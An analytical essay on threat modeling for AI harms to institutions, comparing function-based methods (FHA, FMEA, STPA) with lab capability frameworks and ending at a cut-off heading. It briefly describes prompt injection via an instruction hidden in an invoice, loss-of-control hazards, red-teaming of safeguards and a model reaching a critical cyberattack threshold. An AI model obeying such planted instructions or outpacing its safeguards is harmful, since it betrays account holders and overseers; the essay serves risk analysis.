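# AI Failure Modes and the Core Functions of Institutions

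## What the claim says and how to test it

A failure mode is a specific way a system or process stops doing what it should. Examples include a driverless car not recognising a pedestrian and a chatbot inventing a court case. People who build or oversee artificial intelligence (AI) try to list such failures before anyone gets hurt. They can start with the AI system and ask what it can do and what harm those abilities make possible. Or they can start with the institution where the system works, such as a hospital, court, bank, newsroom or transport network, and ask how AI might stop it doing the job it had long before AI arrived.

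The claim is that in news media, transport, finance, health care and courts, the most severe AI harms fall on the function each institution exists to serve. Beginning with the institution makes most sense if this is true. A hospital, for example, should then worry about diagnosis well before billing software. But if the claim is wrong, a planner who protects the core function may leave the worst harms unaddressed.

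Either list can be used to build a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong, how, through whom and with what harm. Function-based threat modeling means listing the functions that must not fail and then asking how AI could make each one fail. Capability-based threat modeling means listing what an AI system can do and then asking what harm could follow. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on more than 200 recorded incidents and concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to the capabilities of AI models, since many harms came from modest, single-purpose systems. This is a reason to look beyond capabilities, but it does not show that functions predict harm any better.

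The closest published argument to the claim comes from two legal scholars, Hartzog and Silbey (2025). In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another, and so are likely to destroy civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. They reason from how AI systems work, and the damage they describe is mostly gradual. As Hoffmann points out, slow harms rarely appear as single events, so counting incidents could neither confirm nor refute them. The claim about severe incidents is worth testing because it is narrower than theirs and easier to prove wrong.

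### Institutions and what they are for

Sociologists use the word "institution" for complex social forms that reproduce themselves, such as governments, universities, hospitals and legal systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* adds that most are organisations, or systems of organisations, made up of interdependent roles with their own tasks and rules, and that they usually outlast the people in them. An institution is therefore a lasting set of organisations, roles and rules that serves a recognised social purpose. The news media are one institution in this sense, even though they consist of many rival companies.

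The core function of an institution is the task it exists to perform. A supporting function is other work it needs to do, such as hiring, billing or marketing. Supporting functions also matter, since a hospital that cannot pay its nurses will soon be unable to treat patients.

Public trust fits neither heading well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what makes up an institution, such as the judges of a supreme court, from what keeps it in existence, such as citizens' acceptance of the court's authority. Trust belongs in the second category. Nobody at a court has the job of producing it, but the court cannot settle disputes if nobody obeys its rulings.

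Philosophers and sociologists also disagree about what institutions are for. In the philosopher Seumas Miller's account, an institution has a collective end, a good that its members produce together. A university's might be the discovery and spread of knowledge. Critics reply that many members have no such end in mind and work there because they are paid. Structural Marxists and followers of Michel Foucault go further and see the main function of institutions as serving power. On that view, a court whose sentencing algorithm punished the poor more harshly would still be performing its function.

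Even people who agree on the general purpose face a practical difficulty because institutions tend to do several jobs at once. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, gives the example of scientific journals, which judge both whether evidence supports a finding and how much attention the finding deserves. These jobs call for different standards, and replications and negative results have often met the first but not the second. News media likewise inform, entertain and sell advertising. A bank has to keep deposits safe but also lend them out, which always carries some risk.

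### Five functions, fixed in advance

This freedom can make the claim untestable, because a flexible enough definition of function can cover any harm. Suppose thieves use AI to steal a newspaper's subscriber records. A defender of the claim could say that news media exist to keep the public's trust, so the theft attacks their core function. If a hospital's software overcharges thousands of patients, the defender could say that health care exists to provide affordable treatment. If the function can be redefined to fit each incident, no incident could count against the claim, and so none could support it.

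The remedy is to write the functions down first and then leave them alone:

- News media give the public an accurate account of events.
- Transport moves people and goods without injury.
- Finance holds and moves money and grants credit.
- Health care diagnoses and treats.
- Courts find facts and apply existing law with reasons.

Each sentence leaves out something a reasonable person might have included. The first omits holding the powerful to account, and the last omits deterring crime. Keeping the wording fixed matters more than these omissions, but it only partly protects against fitting the sentences to the famous incidents. Anyone writing such sentences in 2026 has already heard of those incidents and may have chosen wording that fits them without meaning to.

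A deeper problem with the transport sentence is that the words "without injury" make almost any crash a failure of the core function. A finding that the worst transport harms involve that function is therefore close to true by definition. Finance has a milder version of this problem, because an institution that handles money will mostly do damage by losing money. The claim is substantive only where a supporting function could plausibly have done comparable harm, so health care and the courts are better tests than transport.

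### Sorting an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is said to have caused or contributed to harm. Official definitions differ mainly over near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, restricts the word to events that actually harmed health, property, communities or the environment, disrupted critical infrastructure, or violated rights. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, also includes near harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between incidents and hazards as an unsettled question, along with when one incident ends and the next begins. If a faulty chatbot misleads a thousand people, that could be one incident or a thousand, and the choice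 changes any percentage based on the count. A workable convention is to treat one harmful event, or one continuous episode with its later lawsuits and investigations, as a single incident.

Each incident then goes under one of four letters:

- (a) The institution's own AI fails at the core function.
- (b) Outsiders use AI to attack the core function.
- (c) AI harms people through a supporting function.
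- (d) The harm belongs to another institution or to none.

Incidents under (a) and (b) support the claim, and incidents under (c) count against it. Incidents under (d) are excluded from the institution's tally, but they still matter to the wider question of where AI does its worst damage. If many severe harms fell under (d), nobody could have predicted them from a list of these institutions' functions.

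The first two letters roughly follow Hoffmann's division between unintentional and intentional harm. Unintentional harm covers errors by the AI, failures of the people meant to oversee it, and "integration harm", where deploying a system in a particular setting causes damage. Intentional harm covers systems built to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. Any of these can also damage a supporting function, so knowing the mechanism is not enough to assign the letter.

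Three conventions settle most of the awkward cases. The first is to code each incident by the task the AI was doing, whatever happened afterwards. If an insurer's algorithm wrongly refuses to pay for an operation, the task was payment and the incident goes under (c), even if the patient then goes untreated. A looser rule would count nearly every supporting function as core, since almost everything in a hospital eventually affects patients.

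Another convention counts someone as an insider if they act in a role that the institution defines. A lawyer who files a brief full of cases that a chatbot made up holds such a role and is not attacking the court, so the incident goes under (a).

The last convention concerns technology companies whose products do part of an institution's work for the public. A chatbot that garbles the day's news goes under (a), although no newsroom runs it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from November 2024 in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. This case also goes under (a), because search is one of the ways an account of events reaches readers. But the change also threatened the outlets' revenue, which is a supporting matter, so a second coder might well choose (c). This convention favors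 the claim, and any conclusion that depends on cases like these deserves less confidence.

The classification of an accident can depend on how broadly transport is defined. In another case from the same dataset, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition. The case goes under (a) if transport includes logistics, because the robot failed to move goods without injury, but under (d) if transport means only roads.

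No published study appears to have sorted AI incidents in this way. Allmendinger and colleagues come closest in scale, having gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and had two language models label them from a codebook written in advance. The labels include the sector, chosen from 47, and whether the harm came from the system's intended use or from misuse, but there is no label for core or supporting function. The sector label cannot stand in for one, because a hospital's diagnostic tool and its billing software could both be labeled health care.

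In a reliability check on 100 incidents, the main coding model reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 against a human coder. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. The kappa for the four letters is unknown, but it would probably be lower, since telling core from supporting work takes more judgement than naming a sector.

Governments could collect the missing information. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's template for incident reports, which has 29 fields. One field records the "business function" in which the incident occurred, with options including human resources, marketing, accounting, production, and "compliance and justice". Another covers links to critical functions such as health care, transport and financial services. News media are not listed. Both fields are optional, and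 neither records whether the function was the one the institution exists to perform, but a researcher could work most of that out from the completed forms.

### How bad is severe?

The claim concerns the *most severe* harms, so it needs a ranking. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge AI risks on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The scale adapts an earlier harm taxonomy, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that the adaptation added quantities to make ratings more objective. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes the full version, which has anchors for ten types of harm. Four of them, slightly shortened, look like this:

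| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to limited restrictions | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
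| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Complete abolition of rights | Global loss of privacy |

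If an incident does several kinds of harm, it is rated at the highest level any of them reaches. The experts used the scale to forecast, but for past incidents it makes sense to rate the harm that occurred, so a near miss gets a low rating however bad it might have been.

On this scale, one road death is a level 3 harm, and so are 99 deaths in a single event. A theft of $5 billion is level 4, even if every victim gets the money back. Level 3 starts at one death or $1 million, and level 4 at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million a death in both cases. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which lowers the figure to $100,000 a death. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level.

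A different scale gives a different order. An older scale that the AI Incident Database has used counts both the death of a small number of people and regional or national financial disruption as "severe". On that scale, the road death ranks equal to the theft, or above it if the theft disrupts nobody beyond its victims. Comparisons between institutions are therefore unreliable. The claim needs only comparisons within each institution, but these are also difficult when core and supporting functions do different kinds of damage. For example, a hospital's diagnostic AI might contribute to 50 deaths while its billing AI leaks the records of two million patients. The deaths are level 3 and the leak is level 4, so under the scale this hospital is evidence against the claim, though few people would agree that the leak was worse.

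Harms to rights and trust are even harder to place on the scale. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre whose taxonomy underlies the scale, calls harm tangible when it is observable, verifiable and definitive. Intangible harm cannot be observed directly or has no physical or material effect, and most of what goes wrong in a court or a newsroom is intangible. For rights, levels 2 and 3 both cover restrictions or violations "affecting thousands" and differ only in their adjectives. One innocent person spending ten years in prison has no obvious place in that column. Under democratic norms, election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns are only level 2, one level below a single road death. Saeri and colleagues concede that anchors on the same level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one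 million. A low score for a court or a newspaper may therefore reflect the wording of the scale more than the size of the harm.

The arithmetic below treats incidents at level 3 or higher as severe, regardless of the scale's labels. Counting only level 4 and above would leave almost no transport incidents, because a single crash almost never kills 100 people.

### Lift and exposure

If most of an institution's severe AI incidents affect its core function, AI failures there may be especially dangerous, or the institution may just use most of its AI there. If nine-tenths of a hospital's AI reads scans, about nine-tenths of its AI failures, severe or not, will concern scans. The amount of AI a function uses is its exposure, which determines how many failures to expect there by chance.

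Lift is a way of allowing for this. It is the core function's share of severe incidents divided by its share of all incidents:

lift = (core share of severe incidents) ÷ (core share of all incidents)

In this invented example, an institution has recorded 200 AI incidents, and 160 of them (80%) touch its core function. Twenty of the 200 are severe, and 16 of those (also 80%) touch the core. The lift is 0.80 ÷ 0.80 = 1. Core incidents and other incidents were equally likely to be severe, at 10% each. The severe cases therefore don't support the idea that severe harm clusters at the core, although 16 out of 20 might impress someone who saw only those cases.

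Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that 120 of the 200 incidents touch the core, including 18 of the 20 severe ones. The lift is then 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5. Severe incidents make up 15% of core incidents and 2.5% of the rest, which is the pattern the claim predicts.

When 80% of all incidents are in the core, the lift cannot exceed 1.25, because the share of severe incidents in the core cannot exceed 100%. A broad statement of function, like the one for finance with its three tasks, therefore makes a high count of core incidents easy to reach and a high lift difficult. A lift calculated from few incidents can also be misleading. In the first invented institution, 20 incidents picked at random would include 18 or more from the core about one time in five, so a lift of 1.13 there would mean very little.

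Gaps in the records can also bias lift. Lift uses the share of all incidents as a proxy for exposure, which hardly anyone measures. The proxy is fair only if the databases are equally likely to record minor failures from every function. They may not be, because they rely on journalism and reporters seldom write about small glitches in hiring software. If the databases miss minor failures in supporting functions, the core share of all incidents will be too large and lift will be too low. If they instead miss minor errors in core functions, which staff catch and correct every day, lift will be too high.

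Saeri and colleagues define an organisation's exposure as how far its people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it, and its sensitivity as how much harm it would suffer if the hazard materialised. They observe that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. The claim applies this idea within a single institution. It holds that the core function is the most sensitive part, where a given failure does the most harm, whether or not it is also the most exposed.

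We cannot calculate a lift from five hand-picked institutions because nobody has counted their minor incidents by function. The five can illustrate how harm reaches a core function. They can also provide counterexamples, since the claim fails for any institution whose worst known AI harm came through a supporting function.

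## How function-based threat modeling works and how well it has predicted failures

Engineers developed most of this method long before AI was a concern. Its closest predecessor is functional hazard assessment, which aircraft designers carry out at the start of a project. They list the aircraft's functions and consider what would happen if the aircraft could not perform each one. *Functional Hazard Assessment* (2015), a manual for air navigation systems, describes this as a top-down process for deciding how safe a system needs to be.

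The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* gives the example of an aircraft, which must control its thrust and flight path, work out its orientation and position, and control its movement on the ground. Controlling movement on the ground includes slowing down, and the aircraft could lose that ability entirely or partly, with or without warning. With a warning, the crew can choose a longer runway and ask for fire engines instead of discovering after touchdown that the brakes have failed.

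Brakes can also come on when they shouldn't, for example during take-off. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, counts both loss of function and malfunction as failures. It defines a latent failure as one that nobody detects and no alarm announces when it occurs. An analyst therefore has six conditions to consider for every function: lost, degraded or wrong, each with or without warning.

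The analyst then rates how bad each condition would be. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* has severity classes from negligible to catastrophic. The more severe the condition, the rarer it has to be. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance document, describes this as an inverse relationship between probability and hazard. For large airliners, a catastrophic condition should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

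The method depends on the experts who list the functions. Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues point out in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)* that the main aviation standard gives little detail on how to identify functions, and that different experts often come up with different ones. A bad list leads to the wrong safety requirements. Later testing may not reveal the mistake, because engineers test the aircraft against those same requirements.

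Mbaye and colleagues, who work at a NASA research centre, also think the conventional method fits autonomous aircraft badly. Software takes over jobs that pilots used to do, such as avoiding a storm. Hazards can arise when nothing has failed, because two systems interact in a way nobody expected. The same failure, such as a drone crash, can be trivial in a field but deadly in a city. AI in a hospital or a bank raises much the same difficulties.

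The FAA leaves sabotage out of its definition of external events. That makes sense for a braking system, but banks, courts and newsrooms deal with people who want them to fail, so analysts who borrow the method for institutions have to add attackers to the analysis themselves.

### A payment assistant, step by step

Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to approve payments. The assistant handles 200,000 payments a day, worth $500 on average, and it releases each one, blocks it or passes it to staff. These numbers are invented.

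The analyst starts with the function and ignores the software. One function of finance is to move money, which here means carrying out the payments that account holders have authorised, in full and on time, and no others. The analyst then works out the consequence and severity of each of the six failure conditions. The severity levels below come from the MIT FutureTech scale for direct financial loss.

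| Failure condition | What happens | Consequence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost, with warning | The assistant crashes and an alarm sounds | Staff approve urgent payments by hand and the rest are a day late | 1 |
| Lost, without warning | Payments to new payees sit in a queue that nobody watches | Some customers miss deadlines and lose deposits | 2 |
| Degraded, with warning | The list of known fraudsters fails to load, so the assistant passes more payments to staff | Long delays | 1 |
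| Degraded, without warning | The assistant keeps using a list that is a month old | Some known fraudsters get paid | 2 |
| Wrong, with warning | The assistant approves a bad payment and the bank recalls it within minutes | Almost none | 1 |
| Wrong, without warning | The assistant approves one payment in 1,000 that nobody authorised | Customers lose $3 million in 30 days | 3 |

An error in one payment in 1,000 affects 200 payments a day, worth $100,000. If nobody notices for 30 days, the total reaches $3 million. A crash that stops every payment looks far more dramatic, but it only delays most of the money.

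The last step is to list the barriers that stop a failure from becoming harm or limit that harm. This bank might check that the payee's name matches the account, text the customer about each payment, and every night compare the day's payments with customers' instructions. The nightly comparison alone would cut the loss to about $100,000, which is level 2. But barriers can fail together. If a fraudster has changed the phone number in the customer's record, the text goes to the fraudster, and the assistant detects nothing wrong because it reads the same record.

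The bank could do all this before choosing an AI model, and keep most of the analysis when it switched models. That is the method's main attraction when the technology changes every few months. It is also a weakness, because an analyst who thinks only about payments may never imagine some of the ways a model can fail. For example, someone could hide an instruction in an invoice, and the assistant might read it and obey. This failure belongs under "wrong, without warning" in the table.

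### Scoring failures, and why the usual score is unsound

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) usually runs in the opposite direction, from the parts up. Warnick (2020) traces it to the US Department of Defense in 1949, after which aerospace, car makers and health care took it up. A team draws a flowchart of a process and lists, for every step, what could fail, why, and with what effect. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10 on three scales, and multiplies the scores:

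risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score means the failure is hard to spot. Suppose the bank's team scores two failures of the payment assistant. In one, a fraudster alters the account number of a company's main supplier and the assistant pays the fraudster. In the other, the assistant approves batches of small duplicate charges that customers rarely notice.

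| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted supplier payments | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Small duplicate charges | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) uses these same scores to explain what is wrong with the calculation. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 3, but the scale doesn't define how much worse, and the product therefore has no definite meaning. The diverted payments and the duplicate charges have the same risk priority number. But if severity 8 means a loss of $5 million and severity 3 means $500, and if occurrence 3 means once in five years and occurrence 8 means once a week, the diverted payments cost $1 million a year on average and the duplicate charges cost $26,000.

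Small changes in judgement can also reverse the order. If the team rates both failures one step more severe, the duplicate charges rise to 256 and the diverted payments only to 216. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, because each result is the product of three scores. The highest possible result is 1,000 and the next is 900, so the gap between two results is a poor measure of the gap between two risks.

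*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a risk assessment of lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. Staff gave treating the wrong patient the maximum severity of 10, but they thought it rare and easy to detect, so its three scores multiplied to only 40 and it ranked 31st out of 36 failures. The highest total, 400, went to coaching patients' breathing unnecessarily, which had a severity of 5. Gilmore and Rowbottom recommend keeping the three scores separate and sorting by severity first. This would also help anyone trying to foresee the worst AI harms, because multiplying the scores can rank the most severe failures near the bottom.

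Hospitals still rank possible failures by multiplying their risk scores. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) did this for 59 possible failures in eight processes at a Finnish children's department. Staff had proposed 19 processes, but seven of the assessments were not completed because nobody had time.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

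A team using FMEA looks for steps that fail, while system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is also meant to catch accidents in which every part works. STPA analysts treat safety as a control problem, in which a person or machine issues commands, receives feedback and has to keep a process within safe limits. They begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states that could lead to those losses. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, look for unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that would produce each one. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, includes unfairness and damage to reputation among the possible losses.

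A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, happens when it should not, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or stops too soon. The payment assistant might fail to release wages that are due, release a payment nobody authorised, release a payment before the fraud check is complete, or keep an account frozen after the customer has proved who they are.

STPA differs most from FMEA in its scenarios. Suppose staff review the payments the assistant passes to them, and the bank retrains the assistant on their decisions. Staff have 40 seconds for each payment and approve nearly all of them. The assistant learns that payments like these are fine and passes on fewer. No component has failed, but the bank has gradually lost its human check. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues more generally that each AI system may work exactly as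 its developers trained it and still create hazards if the right controls are missing.

Analysts can turn a hazard into a requirement by stating its opposite. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does this for the danger that people lose control of advanced AI. One requirement is that safeguards always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. Another is that if they fall short, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. For the bank, a similar pair would be that the assistant must not release unauthorised payments, and that if it does, the bank must notice in time to recall them.

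STPA is increasingly used on AI, now including industrial tools. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) presents STPA as a way to design safe systems, in discussing an AI tool to help operators facing hydrogen leaks.

STPA fits the claim about core functions only loosely, because it starts from losses. Many losses are failures of a core function, as when a bank's customers lose their money. But a bank that also lists loss of privacy would examine its data storage as carefully as its payments. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that analysts can begin with the losses that matter most and extend the work later. Whether they should begin with the core function then depends on which losses are worst, which the analysts decide for themselves.

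### Critical functions in public policy

Governments and regulators apply the same idea to whole economies. In 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a list of 55 national critical functions, such as providing medical care and conducting elections. The Bank of England expects banks and insurers to identify their important business services and set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires stricter terms in technology contracts that support a "critical or important function".

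Some of these schemes handle silent errors better than others. Firms regulated by the Bank of England must express their limit as a length of time, although they can add other measures. A time limit works for a system that has stopped, but a payment assistant that runs on time and pays the wrong people could stay within it. The EU definition covers defective performance as well as interruption.

All three schemes classify a function as critical based on the damage its failure would do, rather than on whether it is part of the institution's purpose. A bank's accounting software could qualify under the EU definition if its failure threatened the bank's finances, even though banks don't exist to keep accounts. The claim about core functions assumes that a list of the most damaging failures would largely match a list of institutional purposes.

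Policymakers could use such lists to study AI. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommended that CISA assess how the most advanced AI systems affect the ten most vulnerable national critical functions, and do so again at least every one or two years. They wanted the assessment to draw on databases of attackers' methods. The assessment would then combine a list of functions with a list of what AI makes possible.

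The first federal assessments of AI risk, which agencies had to submit by January 2024, covered sectors rather than functions. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed them in December 2024. It found that all the assessments identified uses of AI, but none fully evaluated the level of risk, because none had a measure that combined a harm's size and probability. As a result, no agency had fully matched its protective measures to the risks. The assessments therefore cannot be used to determine whether the worst AI harms fall on core functions.

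### How many failures did the lists contain?

Most of the evidence on prediction comes from hospitals, where researchers have checked whether reported incidents appear on an FMEA's list of failures. Shebl and colleagues did this for two intravenous antibiotics at two English teaching hospitals, and Gilmore and Rowbottom did it for lung radiotherapy. *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) studied the planning of high-precision radiotherapy. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) followed a German radiotherapy department for 15 months.

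| Study | Events compared with the list | Events on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 incidents | 13 (59%) |
| Yang and colleagues | 33 near misses | 20 (61%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 incidents | 25 (66%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | 133 relevant reports | 91 (68%) |

The four results are less consistent than they look. In the German department, 68 of the 91 matches were to a single predicted failure, a missing or badly drawn outline of a vulnerable organ. Of the other 65 reports, 23 (35%) matched a predicted failure. The miss rate also depends on the denominator. Yang and colleagues write that FMEA missed 17% of failures because they divide the 13 missed events by all 76 failures that either the team or the incident system had identified. Those 13 are 39% of the 33 events that staff had reported.

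Most of the incidents that the teams had not foreseen were omissions or delays. Of the nine missed antibiotic incidents, seven were doses that patients never received, which was also the most common type of incident in the database. Of the 13 missed in lung radiotherapy, six were delays, three were problems with appointments, and two were scans that nobody took. Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that their team had mostly discussed wrong actions and given little thought to inaction. In functional hazard assessment, analysts consider loss of the function early on, and in STPA they check for missing control actions as a standard step. A team that had begun with "the patient does not get the treatment" might well have caught many of these cases. This is a good argument for starting from functions, although none of these researchers tested it.

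Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, make a similar suggestion based on a different experiment. They studied a service that monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Five people used a health-care version of FMEA and found 72 risks, while a matched group of five used a structured "what if" discussion and found 61. Fewer than half the risks on either list appeared on the other. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated highest had a full match on the other group's list.

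The overlap between the two groups' lists allows a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Potts and colleagues put the total at about 190 risks, of which the two groups had found about 110. The estimate assumes that the groups worked independently, but they had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of tasks. This probably made their lists more alike, so the true total could well be higher.

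The diagram caused some of the misses. It covered only what the service itself controlled, and both groups largely overlooked the risks that arise when patients pass from one organisation to another. Earlier investigations at the service had strongly suggested that these risks were the most serious. The FMEA group raised the problem of patients who misunderstand their treatment, but dropped it because it did not fit any step. Potts and colleagues suggest that a list of functions to fulfil might work better than a list of steps to complete.

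### Are the misses severe?

A method that missed only minor failures would still be useful for foreseeing the worst AI harms. Yang and colleagues found that the 13 events their team missed were significantly less severe than the ones it had foreseen. But an earlier abstract on the same exercise, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), reports that three of the 13 were rated severe or critical in the hospital's own incident system. Whether the missed events were minor therefore seems to depend on who rates them.

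Kornek and colleagues' list contained five of six adverse events, against 17 of 31 near misses. This suggests that they foresaw harmful events better than near misses, but six events are too few for a firm conclusion. After reading the reports, they added 16 failures, which had risk priority numbers about as high as those of the original 23. Only one of the 16 involved AI. A deep-learning model that the department used for research could mistake abnormal but non-cancerous tissue, such as bleeding, for a tumour and mark it for treatment. Staff gave this failure a severity of 8 out of 10. One case is weak evidence, but this one concerns the core function of health care.

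### What incident reports can and cannot show

Staff report only a fraction of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which a hospital's reporting system captured about 6% of the adverse events found in a review of patients' records, and another in which staff reported only 1% of prescribing errors. If the unreported events resemble the reported ones, the percentages in the table may still be about right. But if staff tend not to report the kinds of failure they also don't foresee, the percentages could be too high.

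A predicted failure that never appears in the reports is even harder to interpret. Twelve of the 23 failures on the German list did not appear in 15 months of reports. They may be rare, existing precautions may have prevented them, or staff may not have reported them. Kornek and colleagues could not tell which failures had been prevented and which had gone unreported. Comparing a list with reports can show that the list has gaps, but not that it is complete or that an unobserved failure was wrongly predicted.

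These studies are also weaker tests of prediction than they first appear. The antibiotic incidents had happened before the teams finished their lists, and Yang and colleagues also used past reports, so participants may have remembered some of the events. Kornek and colleagues come closest to a real forecast because they had the list before they collected the reports. Predicting failures is of limited use if nothing changes as a result, and Färlin‐Helin and colleagues note that FMEA studies usually recommend corrective actions but seldom report fewer failures afterwards.

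STPA has even less evidence behind it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Those incidents had already happened, so the engineers may have known where to look. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods on a hypothetical workplace, and STPA performed best. However, only one analyst used each method, so differences between the analysts may explain the result. The methods were also scored against another analysis, which is easier to match than a record of real accidents.

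Using several analysts seems to help. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individuals performed poorly with a related method but their combined lists did much better. Experts who reviewed the apparent false alarms judged that some might be genuine risks. Nobody appears to have compared an STPA of an AI system with the incidents that followed, or to have tested whether analysts who start from an institution's purpose foresee more than analysts who start from a flowchart.

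### Predictions for the five institutions

The payment example suggests what to expect elsewhere. The worst cases should be those in which AI performs the core task wrongly and nothing alerts anyone, because people cannot correct an error they have not noticed. For each institution, that gives one main prediction:

- **News media:** AI gives the public a false account of an event, and it looks like reliable news.
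- **Transport:** An automated vehicle fails to recognise a person in its path and keeps moving.
- **Finance:** AI moves money without its owner's consent, or misjudges credit, many times before anyone checks.
- **Health care:** AI misses a disease or recommends the wrong treatment, and the clinician accepts it.
- **Courts:** AI supplies invented law or false evidence, and a judge relies on it.

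## How capability-based threat modeling works and what it has predicted

Capability-based threat modeling starts from what an AI model can do. The companies that build the most advanced models use it to decide which safeguards a new model needs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's reasoning. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does at least as well as 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

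The method has five steps. Suppose a laboratory worries that criminals will use its next model against banks:

1. Describe a plausible route to severe harm. A gang breaks into hundreds of banks in one weekend and empties the accounts.
2. Find the ability that makes it possible. The gang has few skilled hackers, so it needs a model that can break into well-protected networks without expert help.
3. Set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the harm becomes plausible, and tie it to a score on a test.
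4. Test the model on tasks that stand in for the real thing, such as breaking into a replica of a bank's network.
5. If the model reaches the threshold, apply safeguards. The laboratory might train it to refuse such requests, watch for suspicious use, limit access to vetted customers and protect the model itself from theft.

A laboratory can use a low score to argue that the model cannot do the harm and needs no special safeguards. That argument fails if the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time, because a determined criminal may get more out of it. Tests of the safeguards can also underestimate what a determined attacker could do, so Shah and colleagues would give the "red team", the people who try to defeat the safeguards, extra advantages such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. They concede that this measures how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, and that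 estimating overall risk from the result needs more research.

Laboratories publish their thresholds and promised safeguards in documents such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could open up new ones.

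OpenAI applied capability-based threat modeling in August 2026 to Astra, a model it had not yet released. It could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks, so it paused some work and slowed the model down, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems, without human direction at each stage.

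By then the company had also begun to rewrite the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that sets, tests and revises its own thresholds has a reason to be lenient, because it also bears the expense when its model crosses one.

### Why start with the model?

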